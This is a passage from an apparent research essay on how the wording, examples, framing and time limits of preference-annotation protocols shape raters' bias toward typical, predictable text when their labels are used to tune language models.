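The size of the effect also varies between datasets. In an earlier study that Kern and colleagues summarise, people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, a difference of 7.3 points. In the newer data, the same change of order made a difference of only 1.4 points. Because the effect varies this much, a designer can't correct for a layout by subtracting the effect reported in a published study.

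Kern and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the labels from each arrangement. Among the classifiers for offensive language, the one trained on single-screen labels was the least accurate when tested on labels from all five arrangements, at 77.2% against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Its predictions also disagreed most with those of the others. The single screen needs the fewest clicks, and they suspect it is the most common arrangement in practice.

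For preference collection, the finding applies mostly to protocols that ask several questions about each response. A rater who has just scored correctness may still have errors in mind when giving an overall preference, while one who has just scored coherence may be thinking about how smoothly the text reads. Using each order for half of the raters would at least show whether question order affects the typicality rate.

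Examples in the instructions can influence people more directly than layout. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that paid workers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the most common word pattern among them, and so did about 60% of the questions that the workers then wrote. In one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for somebody's name in much the same words, as did nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

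Such a match could arise because some tasks naturally lead to certain questions. To check this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples in the instructions. For questions about how long events last, 68% began with "how long" when the instructions contained examples and 38% when they didn't. For the dataset with many questions about names, the figures were 32% and 8%. The students also used about twice as many different patterns without examples. With five questions per person, these percentages come from very small numbers, but both differences are large and in the same direction.

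Adding more examples may not help, since workers exaggerated the pattern even in some datasets with relatively long lists of examples. Parmar and colleagues instead recommend more varied examples, for instance by showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool.

These workers were writing, and it is easy to copy a phrase from an example without noticing. Raters, who choose between texts a model has already written, have less opportunity to do that, but they may take the examples as a guide to what the designer wants. Schoch and colleagues imagine a researcher who has spent months reading the output of a new model that makes sentences more formal. The formal sentences the researcher picks as samples for the instructions happen to resemble that output, and raters then favour the model because its sentences look like the samples. The other cases about generated text in their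 article, an opinion paper, are also hypothetical.

Something similar could easily happen with typical text. Designers are likely to take their examples of good responses from an existing chatbot or write something clear and conventional. If every good example opens with a friendly sentence and continues with a tidy list, raters may conclude that good responses look like this. A designer could test this by writing two versions of the instructions, one with conventional examples and one with equally good but less predictable ones, and comparing the typicality rates on the same pairs.

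Schoch and colleagues also warn against leading questions. Asking "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" encourages raters to find A more fluent, which can be avoided by asking how the two compare. Raters may also try to please the people who pay them. In Dell and colleagues' experiment on computer interfaces, participants were more likely to prefer a version when they knew the interviewer had developed it, even if it was worse. Raters have the same reason to choose a response if they can tell that it comes from the company's newest model, or guess that the company likes its style.

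### Telling raters that they are training an AI

People may make different choices when they know a machine will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they consider unfair.

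In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam on the screen as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less). Judging by the test statistics, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation. The two groups responded similarly to fair offers.

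Participants might have hoped for better offers in the later session. In a second experiment, some participants trained an AI that only other people would meet, and they also rejected unfair offers more often. However, participants received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same overall pattern. The researchers also invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. People who had trained an AI in the first session continued to behave as if they were still training one. Raters might likewise carry habits from one project into the next. An experiment on task framing should therefore give each person only one framing, because someone who has worked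 under one may not fully adopt another.

People may behave like this because they want to teach the AI to be fair, or, as Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers didn't ask about motives. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate these explanations by having the AI learn how to respond to offers, including offers that participants might later make themselves. Accepting low offers would have earned participants money at once and taught the AI to accept low offers in future. Participants rejected them anyway, which the researchers take as a sign that people rely more on intuition when they train an AI. This evidence is indirect, because someone who had thought carefully and decided that fairness matters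 more than money would have made the same choice.

If people do rely more on intuition when they train an AI, raters who know the purpose of their work may give more weight to how easily a text reads, which would strengthen their preference for typical text. If they are instead trying to teach the AI how it ought to behave, the result depends on how they think a chatbot should sound. Some may want it to be polite and conventional even though they enjoy livelier writing themselves. Others may be tired of the usual style and vote against it. The experiments don't favour either prediction, because they involved no text and dealt with fairness, which is a moral matter in a way that word choice is not.

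Paid raters generally know that they are helping to train a model, and hiding this would be hard to justify. But a designer can decide how to describe the work, and could ask raters to choose either the response they would rather read themselves or the one a chatbot should give to everyone who makes the same request. The second wording would remind raters that many people may receive the response they pick. That might make them value variety, or it might make them cautious and lead them to choose the safest text.

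### Expecting to carry out the choice

*Instructing children to construct ideas into products alters children's creative idea selection* (van Broekhoven, Belfi and Borghans, 2022) shows that the stated purpose of a choice can make people more cautious. The experiment involved 403 pupils aged 10 to 13 at Dutch primary schools. They rated 20 ideas for improving a toy elephant, such as making it bigger or letting it spit fire. For each idea, they judged how easy it would be to build and how many children out of ten would come up with it.

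They then read that a toy factory was looking for original ideas. About half also read "You will build these ideas", while the others learned that they would build something else. Both groups had the same task, which was to choose the five most original ideas from the list and then the two most original of those.

Pupils who expected to build their ideas chose ones that were easier to build by 1.16 points on a five-point scale, or about one standard deviation. Their choices were also less original by 0.43 points, or 0.38 standard deviations. The results were similar when the researchers used ratings by seven teachers and creativity researchers instead of the pupils' own.

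Original ideas tend to be harder to build, so pupils who only wanted something easy would also have chosen less original ideas. Van Broekhoven and colleagues therefore estimated the influence of originality and ease of building together. Among pupils who did not expect to build anything, each additional point of originality raised the odds of choosing an idea by 20% when ease of building was equal. Among those who did, the estimates imply an increase of only about 3%, even though these pupils had read an explicit instruction to choose original ideas.

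The pupils had reason to be cautious, since they had to build what they chose from paper, string and foam balls while their classmates watched. Raters don't have to carry out the response they prefer, and a strange sentence is no harder to produce than an ordinary one. The pupils also chose among short ideas that the researchers had written in plain words, so the experiment didn't test whether people prefer familiar phrasing. It is most relevant to prompts that ask for ideas or plans. If raters are told that users will act on the responses, they may favour the plan that looks most likely to work, which is often the more conventional one. That would be an improvement for medical advice, but not for a list of plots for a novel, which are meant to be original.

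Some raters do face consequences, because a company may check their labels against those of a researcher or other raters and base their pay or future work on the result. Van Broekhoven and colleagues mention an earlier laboratory experiment in which undergraduates made their ideas more feasible when they expected someone to evaluate them. A rater who expects a check has a similar reason to pick the response that most people would pick, whatever the question asks for. A designer who wants raters to reward unusual responses therefore has to consider the payment rules as well as the instructions.

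## Asking raters to value originality

A designer could tell raters to reward unusual responses. Psychologists have tested such an instruction with short ideas instead of chatbot responses, and a small change in the question had a large effect on which ideas people chose.

### "Best" and "most creative"

In three related experiments, undergraduates chose among ideas for improving the teaching in a psychology department. *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2014) describes the one that most resembles annotation, in which 85 students read a list of 50 ideas from other people, ranging from ordinary to highly original. About half the students had to pick the four "best" ideas and the others the four "most creative". Two judges had already scored each idea from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for originality, meaning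 how innovative and unusual it was.

| | Students asked for the "best" | Students asked for the "most creative" | Average of all 50 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of chosen ideas | 1.96 | 2.78 | 2.18 |
| Feasibility of chosen ideas | 3.00 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| Satisfaction with the choice (out of 5) | 4.27 | 3.76 | |

The gap in originality is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for such a small change in wording. Students who looked for the best ideas picked less original ones than they would have by choosing at random. They said they had mostly tried to choose ideas that they would like to see put into practice (4.6 out of 5) and that were feasible (3.8). Their choices were hardly more feasible than the list as a whole, so what they personally wanted probably mattered more than feasibility.

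Students asked to choose creative ideas seem to have taken "creative" to mean "original." Across all 85 students, trying to choose creative ideas correlated at 0.84 with trying to choose original ones. That figure pools the two groups, so the instructions produced part of the correlation.

Raters are usually asked "Which is better?", which is close to the wording that led students away from original ideas. They may pick the response they would like to receive, and the question includes no instruction to do otherwise. But the students chose among short ideas, some of which the researchers had rephrased for clarity. The experiment therefore provides evidence about a preference for familiar ideas but very little about a preference for familiar wording.

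In *Errors in Idea Evaluation*, Blair and Mumford (2007) asked 165 undergraduates to imagine advising a charitable foundation and to pick the better project idea from each of 72 pairs, a format also used in preference annotation. Trained judges had scored the ideas on twelve attributes and considered every idea reasonably useful. Participants chose original ideas 40% of the times they appeared and risky ones 41%, compared with an average of 48% across the attributes. They chose ideas that were easy to understand 53% of the time and ideas that fitted social norms 57%.

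This looks much like a preference for the typical, although the two ideas in a pair could differ in several ways at once. Raters also did not always favor ideas that were easy to picture. Ideas with a complete description should be easy to picture, but they did worst, at 33%.

Blair and Mumford also told half of the participants that their final recommendations would be compared with other people's. This had no significant effect on which attributes they preferred. Raters who expect to be checked may therefore not become much more conventional, but the participants were students with no pay or future work at stake.

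### One criterion or two

The foundation's stated goal was to find projects that were both new and useful, but participants still tended to turn down original ideas. In an earlier experiment that tested a double criterion directly, Rietzschel's group had 55 psychology students write down ideas for 15 minutes and then choose their best one. About half read that a good idea is both original and feasible, while the others had to decide for themselves what "best" meant. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly in originality or feasibility.

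The definition did affect what students thought was important. Those who had read it rated the importance of choosing an original idea at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.7 in the other group. But both groups rated feasibility at 4.1, so it remained more important than originality even to students who had read that both counted.

Rietzschel and his co-authors then tried asking for originality alone, in an experiment published in 2014. They had 102 students write ideas for 20 minutes and choose one. Half were told to aim for originality both when writing and when choosing, and the rest were told to draw on their experience as students. Those who aimed for originality chose ideas that scored 2.64 for originality, well above the average of 2.31 for all their ideas. The others chose ideas that scored 2.12, about the same as their average of 2.19. The chosen ideas were about equally feasible in both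 groups.

The experiment also varied how broad the topic was. Students who wrote only about lectures had more original ideas than those who wrote about teaching in general, but the ideas they chose were not significantly more original. Rietzschel and colleagues concluded that only the creativity instructions led people to select more creative ideas. If raters behave similarly, just showing them more unusual responses may not lead them to choose more unusual ones.

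One criterion may work better than two because people see originality and feasibility as opposites. In both the list experiment and the 2014 experiment, students who tried harder to choose original ideas tried less hard to choose feasible ones. Someone asked to satisfy both criteria must decide how much of one to give up for the other, and can do so according to their usual taste while still believing that they have followed the instructions.

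This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that naming two criteria fails is weaker than it looks. In the experiment with 55 students, those who had read the double criterion chose ideas with an average originality of about 2.5, compared with about 2.1 for the others, although both groups had written equally original ideas. The difference before rounding is 0.32 points, with a standard error of about 0.2, estimated from the spread of the scores. The true effect could therefore be zero, or as large as the half-point difference in the 2014 experiment. In another experiment by the same research group, people chose from ready-made sets of ideas, and the double criterion again made no significant difference. The results suggest that naming two criteria has a smaller effect than naming one, but they do not show that it has no effect.

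The size of the effect for a single criterion is also uncertain. The comparison group in the 2014 experiment was told to rely on experience, and the students who aimed for originality had been doing so for 20 minutes before they chose. *A Systematic Review of Creativity Evaluation and Creativity Selection Measurement Tasks* (2024) found that researchers use many different tasks and have no common way to measure how well people select ideas. A designer can expect a single criterion to move choices towards originality, but can't use these experiments to predict by how much. The Dutch pupils who expected to build their ideas, however, largely disregarded such an instruction.

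### What the instruction costs

In both experiments with a single criterion, students who looked for creative or original ideas were less satisfied with their choices. The difference was about half a point out of five in the list experiment and slightly less in the 2014 experiment.

If raters answer "Which is more original?", a reward model trained on their preference labels predicts what people consider original instead of what they like. A model tuned with that reward model could then give answers that most users like less when they see only one. This may be worth it for story ideas, where many people make the same request and benefit from getting different answers, but it would be a mistake for a question about tax deadlines.

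Dissatisfaction might also weaken the instruction's effect over time. The students chose only once, but a rater who has to choose responses they dislike, hundreds of times a week, may go back to choosing the ones they enjoy. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether that happens.

Asking for originality may also lead raters to choose worse ideas. In the list experiment, some students rated all 50 ideas for originality, feasibility and desirability before choosing, and the rest rated them afterwards. Among those who rated first, students asked for creative ideas chose less feasible ones than students asked for the best ideas (2.73 compared with 3.13). Among those who chose first, feasibility was almost the same under both wordings. Perhaps rating the ideas made students more aware of which ones were original but impractical, and they assumed the researchers wanted these.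 A protocol that collects detailed scores before the overall choice could have the same effect.

### Recognising an original response

Asking raters to choose the more original response only works if they can tell which one that is. The students in the list experiment could, at least as a group, since their average originality ratings agreed closely with those of the two judges (a reliability coefficient of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet students who had rated every idea before choosing did not choose significantly more original ones. People who ask themselves which idea is best seem to pass over original ideas knowingly.

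However, an average over 85 people hides individual mistakes, and a preference pair may have only one or a few raters. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007) studied these mistakes in *Idea evaluation*. They asked 181 undergraduates to imagine managing teams at an advertising agency. Participants read emails from six teams developing campaigns for a health club or a travel company, and rated each campaign's originality from 1 to 5. The researchers had written the campaigns to be low, medium or high in originality, and a panel of psychologists had confirmed these levels.

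Participants' ratings were off by an average of 1.23 points for the highly original campaigns, compared with 0.83 for the medium ones and 0.91 for the unoriginal ones. They tended to rate the highly original campaigns too low, perhaps partly because some of those campaigns did not seem very original. The example that Licuanan and colleagues print offers discounts and gift certificates to health-club members who bring in friends, which many readers would consider ordinary.

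Some participants had to write a paragraph or two about the originality of the team's idea before rating it. When the emails contained no distracting material, these participants' ratings of highly original campaigns were off by 0.91 points, compared with 1.29 in the other conditions. The overall statistical test was significant, but this difference is only about one and a half times its standard error. Writing did not clearly help when the emails were more complicated. An hour and a half of training on creativity in teams seemed to help about as much as writing did.

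A paragraph for every preference pair would take far too long. A designer could instead ask raters a quick question about originality before the main one, but the list experiment gives little reason to expect this to have much effect as long as the main question is still which response is better.

### What raters take "creative" to mean

Asking raters to judge creativity seemed reliable in the experiments on ideas, but in studies of whole stories, people who were asked about creativity reached opposite verdicts on text written by language models.

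Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, paired 100 narratives by people with 100 by language models. At least two of 18 trained annotators read each pair and picked the more creative narrative. By majority vote, they chose the human one in 88 of the 100 pairs. The paper's printed instructions for such comparisons define creativity in terms of how predictable the plot is and how original its events are.

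*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compares stories of about five sentences by 60 people and 60 language models. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Members of the public rated the models' stories as more creative than the human ones. But the ratings of two research assistants with creative-writing experience generally agreed with automatic measures, by which the human stories were more novel, surprising and varied. The paper also describes an earlier study by Orwig and colleagues that used the same kind of story, in which non-experts found no significant difference in creativity between people and ChatGPT models.

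| | Lu and colleagues | Ismayilzada and colleagues | Orwig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Narratives and film plots | Stories of about five sentences | Stories of about five sentences |
| Human writers | Experts | Members of the public | Ordinary people |
| Models | Language models | 60 different models | GPT-3 or GPT-4 at varying temperatures |
| Who judged | 18 trained annotators | 96 non-experts and two trained assistants | Non-experts |
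| Form of the answer | Choice between two texts | Separate scores for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness | One overall creativity score |
| Judged more creative | Human texts | Model texts by non-experts, human texts by the trained assistants | Neither |

The studies differ in too many ways for their results to show which difference mattered. Expert writers may have produced better plots than members of the public, and a plot has more room for a twist than five sentences do. The clearest comparison is within Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, where experts and non-experts read the same stories and disagreed. The researchers found that the non-experts' ratings depended mainly on linguistic complexity, such as the number of words, while the experts' ratings depended more on complexity of meaning. The two groups differed even though all the human judges had detailed explanations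 of creativity, novelty, surprise and effectiveness.

The two assistants differed from the non-experts in exposure as well as training. They rated all 431 stories, while the average non-expert rated about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurs 33 times in the models' stories, so the average non-expert would have seen it about once. A phrase that seems original at first may seem formulaic after many repetitions, so the assistants' lower opinion of the models' stories could come from exposure as much as from expertise. If a company hires new raters for every project, those raters might therefore judge formulas that models often use to be creative, even when the question is carefully worded.

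Lu and colleagues' measurements also suggest that asking for creativity may not reduce the typicality weight α. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, averaged 7.0 for the human narratives and 7.4 for the models', a negligible difference given how widely the scores varied. The annotators strongly preferred the human narratives even though the two sets were about equally predictable word by word. The human narratives did contain fewer stock phrases. On an index of how much of a text consists of phrases not found in a large collection of web pages, they scored 0.72 and the models' narratives 0.53.

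The same happened with practical problems. Lu and colleagues compared conventional solutions with unconventional ones, which use everyday objects for things they were not designed for, after rewriting both in a similar style. The two kinds of solution had almost identical perplexity, at 14.1 and 14.0. A surprising idea in plain words can be as probable, token by token, as a conventional one. Raters who learn to reward original ideas might therefore stop favouring probable text without starting to favour improbable text, and the typicality rate would fall towards 50% but not below it. The rate could also stay the same if raters still preferred familiar phrasing when ideas were equally original.

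### Two draft guidelines

A designer who simply adds originality to an existing list of qualities might write this:

> Choose the better response. A good response is helpful, accurate, clear and creative.

The guideline leaves raters to balance the four qualities themselves. The word "better" encourages them to choose the response they would like to receive, and three of the four qualities can favour the more conventional one. The guideline doesn't define "creative", so one rater may look for an unexpected idea and another for elaborate vocabulary. It also applies to every prompt, including those for which nobody wants a creative answer.

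A better version would limit the request to certain prompts and tell raters in which order to consider the qualities:

> Some prompts ask for something invented, such as a story, a joke or a list of ideas. For these, first rule out any response that ignores part of the request or does not make sense. If both responses pass, ignore unusual vocabulary and choose the one whose main idea fewer people would have thought of. For all other prompts, choose the response that is more useful to the person asking.

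Under this guideline, raters first check that responses are good, then choose between those that are by originality. Because they apply one criterion at a time, they never have to weigh clarity against surprise. The definition of originality is based on a question that the Dutch pupils answered about each idea. This definition is easier to picture than "creative", and it directs raters' attention to how common an idea is among many answers.

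No experiment has tested this guideline. One weakness is that a rater who dislikes an unfamiliar story can reject it as nonsensical before considering its originality. A few worked examples of strange but coherent responses might prevent this, as long as they vary enough that raters don't start looking for one kind of strangeness. Raters may also be poor at guessing what other people would think of, especially if they haven't read many answers to the same prompt.

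The guideline also discards information. If both responses make sense but one is much better written, the label records only which idea is less common. A reward model fitted to such labels learns little about quality above the minimum. To avoid this, the designer could ask raters which response does the task better and which idea is less common, then fit a reward model to each set of answers. The developer could then decide how much originality should count for each type of prompt and change that later without collecting new labels. Asking two questions takes more time per pair and introduces the question-order effects described earlier.

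Telling raters to ignore unusual vocabulary is also deliberate. It helps keep them from rewarding responses that look original only because they contain rare words, but it doesn't reduce a preference for familiar phrasing. For poetry or advertising slogans, where much of the value is in the wording, a designer would have to leave that instruction out and accept the risk that raters will mistake rare words for originality.

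### Warning raters against familiarity

Instead of asking for originality, a designer could tell raters not to prefer a response just because it sounds familiar or reads smoothly. In principle, this warning fits the definition of typicality bias better, because it only asks raters to drop an existing preference and judge on quality, without giving them a new preference for originality. It would also suit factual questions, where originality has no value but raters can still choose a wrong answer because it is smoothly written.

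The fluency research described earlier gives some reason to think a warning could work. The warning offers raters another explanation for the pleasant feeling of easy reading, so they may discount that feeling. But raters must also judge how much of their preference comes from familiarity, which they cannot observe, so they may correct too little or penalise every response that reads well.

Juzek and Ward's results hint at the second possibility, since raters seemed to mark down abstracts containing "nuanced" without being warned. A warning might make raters react this way to every chatbot habit they recognise. They would then reject the familiar opening sentence but still favour typical text that they do not recognise as typical.

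In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) gave a similar warning to six annotators who judged 900 pairs of pictures. The instructions told them to consider only how well each picture matched the prompt, and not to prefer one for being more common, realistic, attractive or prototypical. Each prompt described a simple scene, such as an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch in the background. One picture matched the prompt but showed an atypical animal, such as a cockroach. The other showed a more typical animal, such as a cat, but got a detail like the branch wrong.

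The majority chose the correct picture in 91% of the pairs with animals, 86% of those with people and 82% of those with objects. These results are good, but they do not show that the warning helped, because all six annotators received it. Unlike a choice between two good stories, the task also had a correct answer, which annotators could find by counting branches.

The design could not detect overcorrection either. The correct picture always showed the less typical subject, so a person who picked the odder picture every time would have had a perfect score. A test of a warning for text would need a group of raters who don't receive the warning and some pairs in which the more typical response is clearly better. If warned raters got those pairs wrong more often than unwarned raters, the warning would be too strong.

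Overcorrection matters because tuning would amplify it, just as it amplifies a preference for typical text. Suppose a base model tells three sensible jokes, each with probability 30%, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over 1,000 garbled ones. If raters overcorrect so far that α = −β/2, the exponent γ is 0.5, and ideal tuning takes the square root of each probability before rescaling. The square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so the sensible jokes add up to 1.64. The square root of each garbled joke's probability, 0.0001, is 0.01, so the garbled jokes add up to 10. If nothing else influenced the reward, the tuned model would tell a garbled joke 86% of the time.

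In practice, raters also object to nonsense. If this lowers a garbled joke's reward by 0.5 and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the joke's share by exp(−5) before rescaling, and garbled jokes fall to about 4% of the total. The calculation assumes ideal tuning, but it shows why an instruction to value originality needs a firm requirement that the response make sense. A warning against familiarity needs the same requirement, because a rater who reads "do not prefer a response because it reads smoothly" could easily conclude that they should tolerate text that is hard to follow.

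Warning raters also means asking them to distrust their first reaction, which may not help them choose original text. According to the University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (2020), people who chose ideas intuitively picked more original ones than people who deliberated. For invented material, a positive instruction has better support than a warning, because it changed what people chose, at least in the idea experiments. For factual prompts, a designer could try a narrower warning that tells raters what to check, such as "A response can read well and still be wrong. Check the claims before you compare the writing."

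## Setting the time for each judgment

Raters need time to read both responses to the end and check their claims. A designer can limit the time for each pair, require a minimum or let raters set their own pace. Any of these could change how strongly raters favour typical text, but psychological research supports opposite predictions about the direction. Some research suggests that people in a hurry choose what is familiar and easy to process. Other experiments found that people who trusted their intuition chose more original ideas than people who reasoned carefully.

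### Why hurry might favour typical text

A rater notices within a few sentences whether a response is easy to read, but needs longer to find a factual error or see where an odd story is going. A rater with little time may therefore judge mostly on ease of reading.

Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, studied a similar shortcut in judgments of fact. Someone asked which of two cities is larger, for example, can choose the one whose name comes to mind more easily. Across four experiments, people could tell which of two things they had recalled more easily, and their judgments, especially the fast ones, tended to agree with the shortcut. But an answer that comes to mind easily also comes quickly, so fast judgments would fit the shortcut even if nobody felt hurried. The result therefore doesn't show that time pressure makes people use it.

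Research on recognition has found that people who recognise only one of two names often assume it belongs to the larger thing, and that they do this more often when time is short. Setting recognition aside takes extra time. But raters recognise almost every word in both responses, so this shortcut can't help them choose.

The experiment with circles described earlier is closer to a rater's task, because people judged how attractive the circles were. It also varied the viewing time directly, and the advantage of high-contrast circles had disappeared by ten seconds. Text may behave differently, because ten seconds is enough to see any circle clearly, but a clumsy sentence may be just as clumsy on a second reading.

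Careful thought may not protect raters from shortcuts either. In *Think or blink*, Hilbig, Scholl and Pohl (2010) question whether relying on recognition is intuitive. They assume that intuitive thinking is already fast and effortless, so a shortcut that saves effort would mainly help people who are trying to deliberate. A rater told to weigh every response thoroughly might therefore fall back on ease of reading because the full task is so tiring.

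### Time for interest to develop

Extra time might also help unusual text directly. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics* (Graf and Landwehr, 2015) sets out the pleasure-interest model, in which people immediately feel pleasure or displeasure at an object, depending on how easily they process it. If they have a reason to look further, they may make sense of something that was difficult at first, and the drop in difficulty makes the object interesting.

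In 2017, Graf and Landwehr published a test of the model with 424 online participants and nine abstract pictures. Other people had already rated how easy the pictures were to think about. Some participants rated each picture on gut feeling, while the others first had to concentrate on finding a suitable title and write it down. Within each group, some people rated how pleasing the pictures were and others rated how interesting they were.

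Easier pictures were more pleasing, and inventing a title weakened this relationship but did not remove it. Inventing a title also made easy and difficult pictures more interesting by about the same amount, although under the model difficult pictures should have more to gain. Graf and Landwehr explain this by two influences that cancel out. A difficult picture offers more to work out, while an easy one is pleasant from the start, and some of that pleasure may enter the ratings of interest. When they separated the two statistically, the gain from working a picture out was significant but tiny, at most about 0.03 standard deviations per step in difficulty. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that thinking reduces the advantage of easy material, but weak evidence that it gives difficult material an advantage of its own.

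In a second experiment, 502 people rated typical and unusual designs for chairs, lamps and bikes in mock advertisements. Some advertisements had an odd background, such as a park behind a chair, which Graf and Landwehr expected to make people look more carefully. For chairs and lamps, people found the typical designs more pleasing and more attractive, and the unusual ones more interesting. The odd background reduced the typical designs' advantage. Overall attractiveness was more closely related to pleasure than to interest, so a rater who finds one response more interesting may still choose the other when asked which is better.

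But people preferred the unusual bikes on every measure, with either background. Graf and Landwehr left the bikes out of the main analysis after seeing the results. They had reasons to think the pictures were unsuitable, but one of the three products still went against the expected preference for typical designs.

Neither experiment controlled how long people had. Inventing a title takes time but also gives people something to do with it, and the odd background changed only the picture. The model also includes motivation, because people stop at their first response unless something makes them go on. A longer time limit may therefore have no effect on raters who have no reason to use it.

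Asking raters to write a short title for each response before choosing would be closer to what Graf and Landwehr tested. Their participants earned only 45 cents for about eleven minutes, but those who wrote titles and rated pleasure still reported being thorough. They rated their own thoroughness at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 among those who gave gut-level ratings. Writing titles would slow down every judgment, so it suits stories and other fiction best, where the response that is harder to get into may be the better one.

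### Choosing ideas by intuition

The experiments on intuitive choice mentioned earlier, which Wronska (2020) describes in the University of Groningen's article, lead to the opposite prediction. Yuxi Zhu and colleagues at Radboud University gave participants 18 ideas for encouraging train travel and asked them to pick the six most creative. Creativity experts had already evaluated the ideas. All participants read that a creative idea had to be original and useful. Half had to choose intuitively and half by careful analysis.

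The intuitive participants were faster than the deliberating participants and chose ideas that were more original and equally useful. Only the intuitive participants' choices were more creative and original than the average of the 18 ideas. A second experiment, which reversed the order in which people selected and rated the ideas, gave the same result.

In Rietzschel's experiments, telling people that a good idea is both original and feasible made no significant difference to their choices. Zhu gave all participants a similar definition, but it seems to have worked only for those who chose by feel. Wronska attributes this to analysis drawing attention to what might go wrong in practice, which counts against original ideas. That fits with Rietzschel's students trading originality against feasibility. However, the experiments comparing intuition with deliberation had no group without instructions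 about how to think, so intuition may have improved people's choices or deliberation may have made them worse. If deliberation made them worse, telling raters who already decide casually to use their intuition would not help.

Zhu's team changed how people thought, which led them to take less time. A time limit, by contrast, can cut into reading as well as reasoning. A person can read eighteen short ideas in a minute or two and then choose based on a feeling about all of them, but a rater with two long responses and a tight limit may have to choose based on a feeling about the opening paragraphs.

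Both predictions may be right, because they concern different features of a response. Hurried raters could rely more on smooth wording and worry less about whether an idea is practical, which would lead them to favour original ideas in familiar prose. The typicality weight α depends on the probability of every token, and Lu and colleagues found that conventional and unconventional solutions in similar wording were equally predictable. A faster protocol might therefore raise α even as raters choose more original ideas, and a designer who measured only α or only originality would misjudge the effect.

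An earlier study from the same research group varied what people did before they chose. Ritter, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis (2012), in *Creativity*, asked 112 students to list ideas for making the wait at a supermarket checkout more bearable and then pick their most creative one. One group began listing immediately, another first thought about the problem for two minutes, and a third first spent two minutes clicking on circles on a computer screen. The third group was the most likely to pick the idea that trained raters also considered their best. The students who began immediately did worse, even though their lists were the shortest, at about four ideas each, which should have made it easier to pick the best idea by chance. A second experiment with 68 students had the same result, and the distracted students were also better at identifying their least creative idea.

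The students who thought and those who clicked both had two minutes, so the amount of time can't explain the result. Ritter and colleagues believe that people keep working on a problem unconsciously while they attend to something else. Other psychologists have had trouble reproducing the related claim that distraction improves choices among complicated options. In one series of experiments, people never decided better after a distraction. Another series used the conditions that had previously produced the strongest effects, and the only significant advantage was for conscious thought. These experiments didn't involve selecting creative ideas, but they cast doubt on Ritter and colleagues' explanation.

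Independent evidence on how people evaluate ideas is scarce. *The Role of Intuition in the Generation and Evaluation Stages of Creativity*, a review, examined only two studies that dealt exclusively with evaluating ideas. In one, expert judges assessed products either intuitively or analytically against fixed criteria. Researchers also define and measure intuition in such different ways that their results are difficult to replicate. Two members of Zhu's team, Ritter and Dijksterhuis, also ran the checkout study, so the two sets of experiments support each other less strongly than work from separate laboratories would. An instruction to choose intuitively is easy to try on requests for stories or ideas, but the evidence is too limited to make it a standard part of a protocol.

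### How long raters take

Without strict time limits, raters' speeds can differ greatly. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates, chosen from 70 applicants partly for their experience in reviewing stories, had seven days to compare 60 pairs of short stories of about 500 words. Each student received $100. For each pair, they answered five questions about qualities such as authenticity and engagement and one about their overall preference. The fastest student's median time per pair was 108 seconds, and the slowest student's was 418 seconds.

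Reading the 1,000 words in a pair takes about 250 seconds at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading. The table compares this with the two extremes, assuming every pair took the median time.

| | Seconds per pair | Words per minute | Hours for 60 pairs | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest student | 108 | 556 | 1.8 | $56 |
| Someone who reads 240 words a minute | 250 | 240 | 4.2 | $24 |
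| Slowest student | 418 | 144 | 7.0 | $14 |

The fastest student must have read even faster than the speed implied by the table, because the 108 seconds include answering six questions. If each answer took three seconds, 90 seconds were left for the stories, so the student read at 667 words a minute. Few people can read fiction closely at that speed.

The researchers kept this student's answers because the student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because removing the answers changed the overall results by no more than 1.9 percentage points. Neither reason is very reassuring, since people can skim at a steady pace and someone who answered at random could have passed the second check. The study compared models trained to reason at length before they answer with models without that training, and the seven students together preferred the reasoning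 model's story 55.2% of the time. If one of them had chosen at random for every pair, removing that person's answers would have changed the result by only 0.9 points. Any two students agreed on their overall preference just 51.9% of the time, so there was little shared opinion to make a careless reader's answers stand out.

The study also provides something like a typicality rate. A Llama model scored the reasoning model's story as the less predictable one in all 60 pairs. The students therefore chose the more predictable story only 44.8% of the time, whereas all the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined had rates above 50%. The result is too uncertain to show that interested readers with plenty of time lose their preference for typical text.

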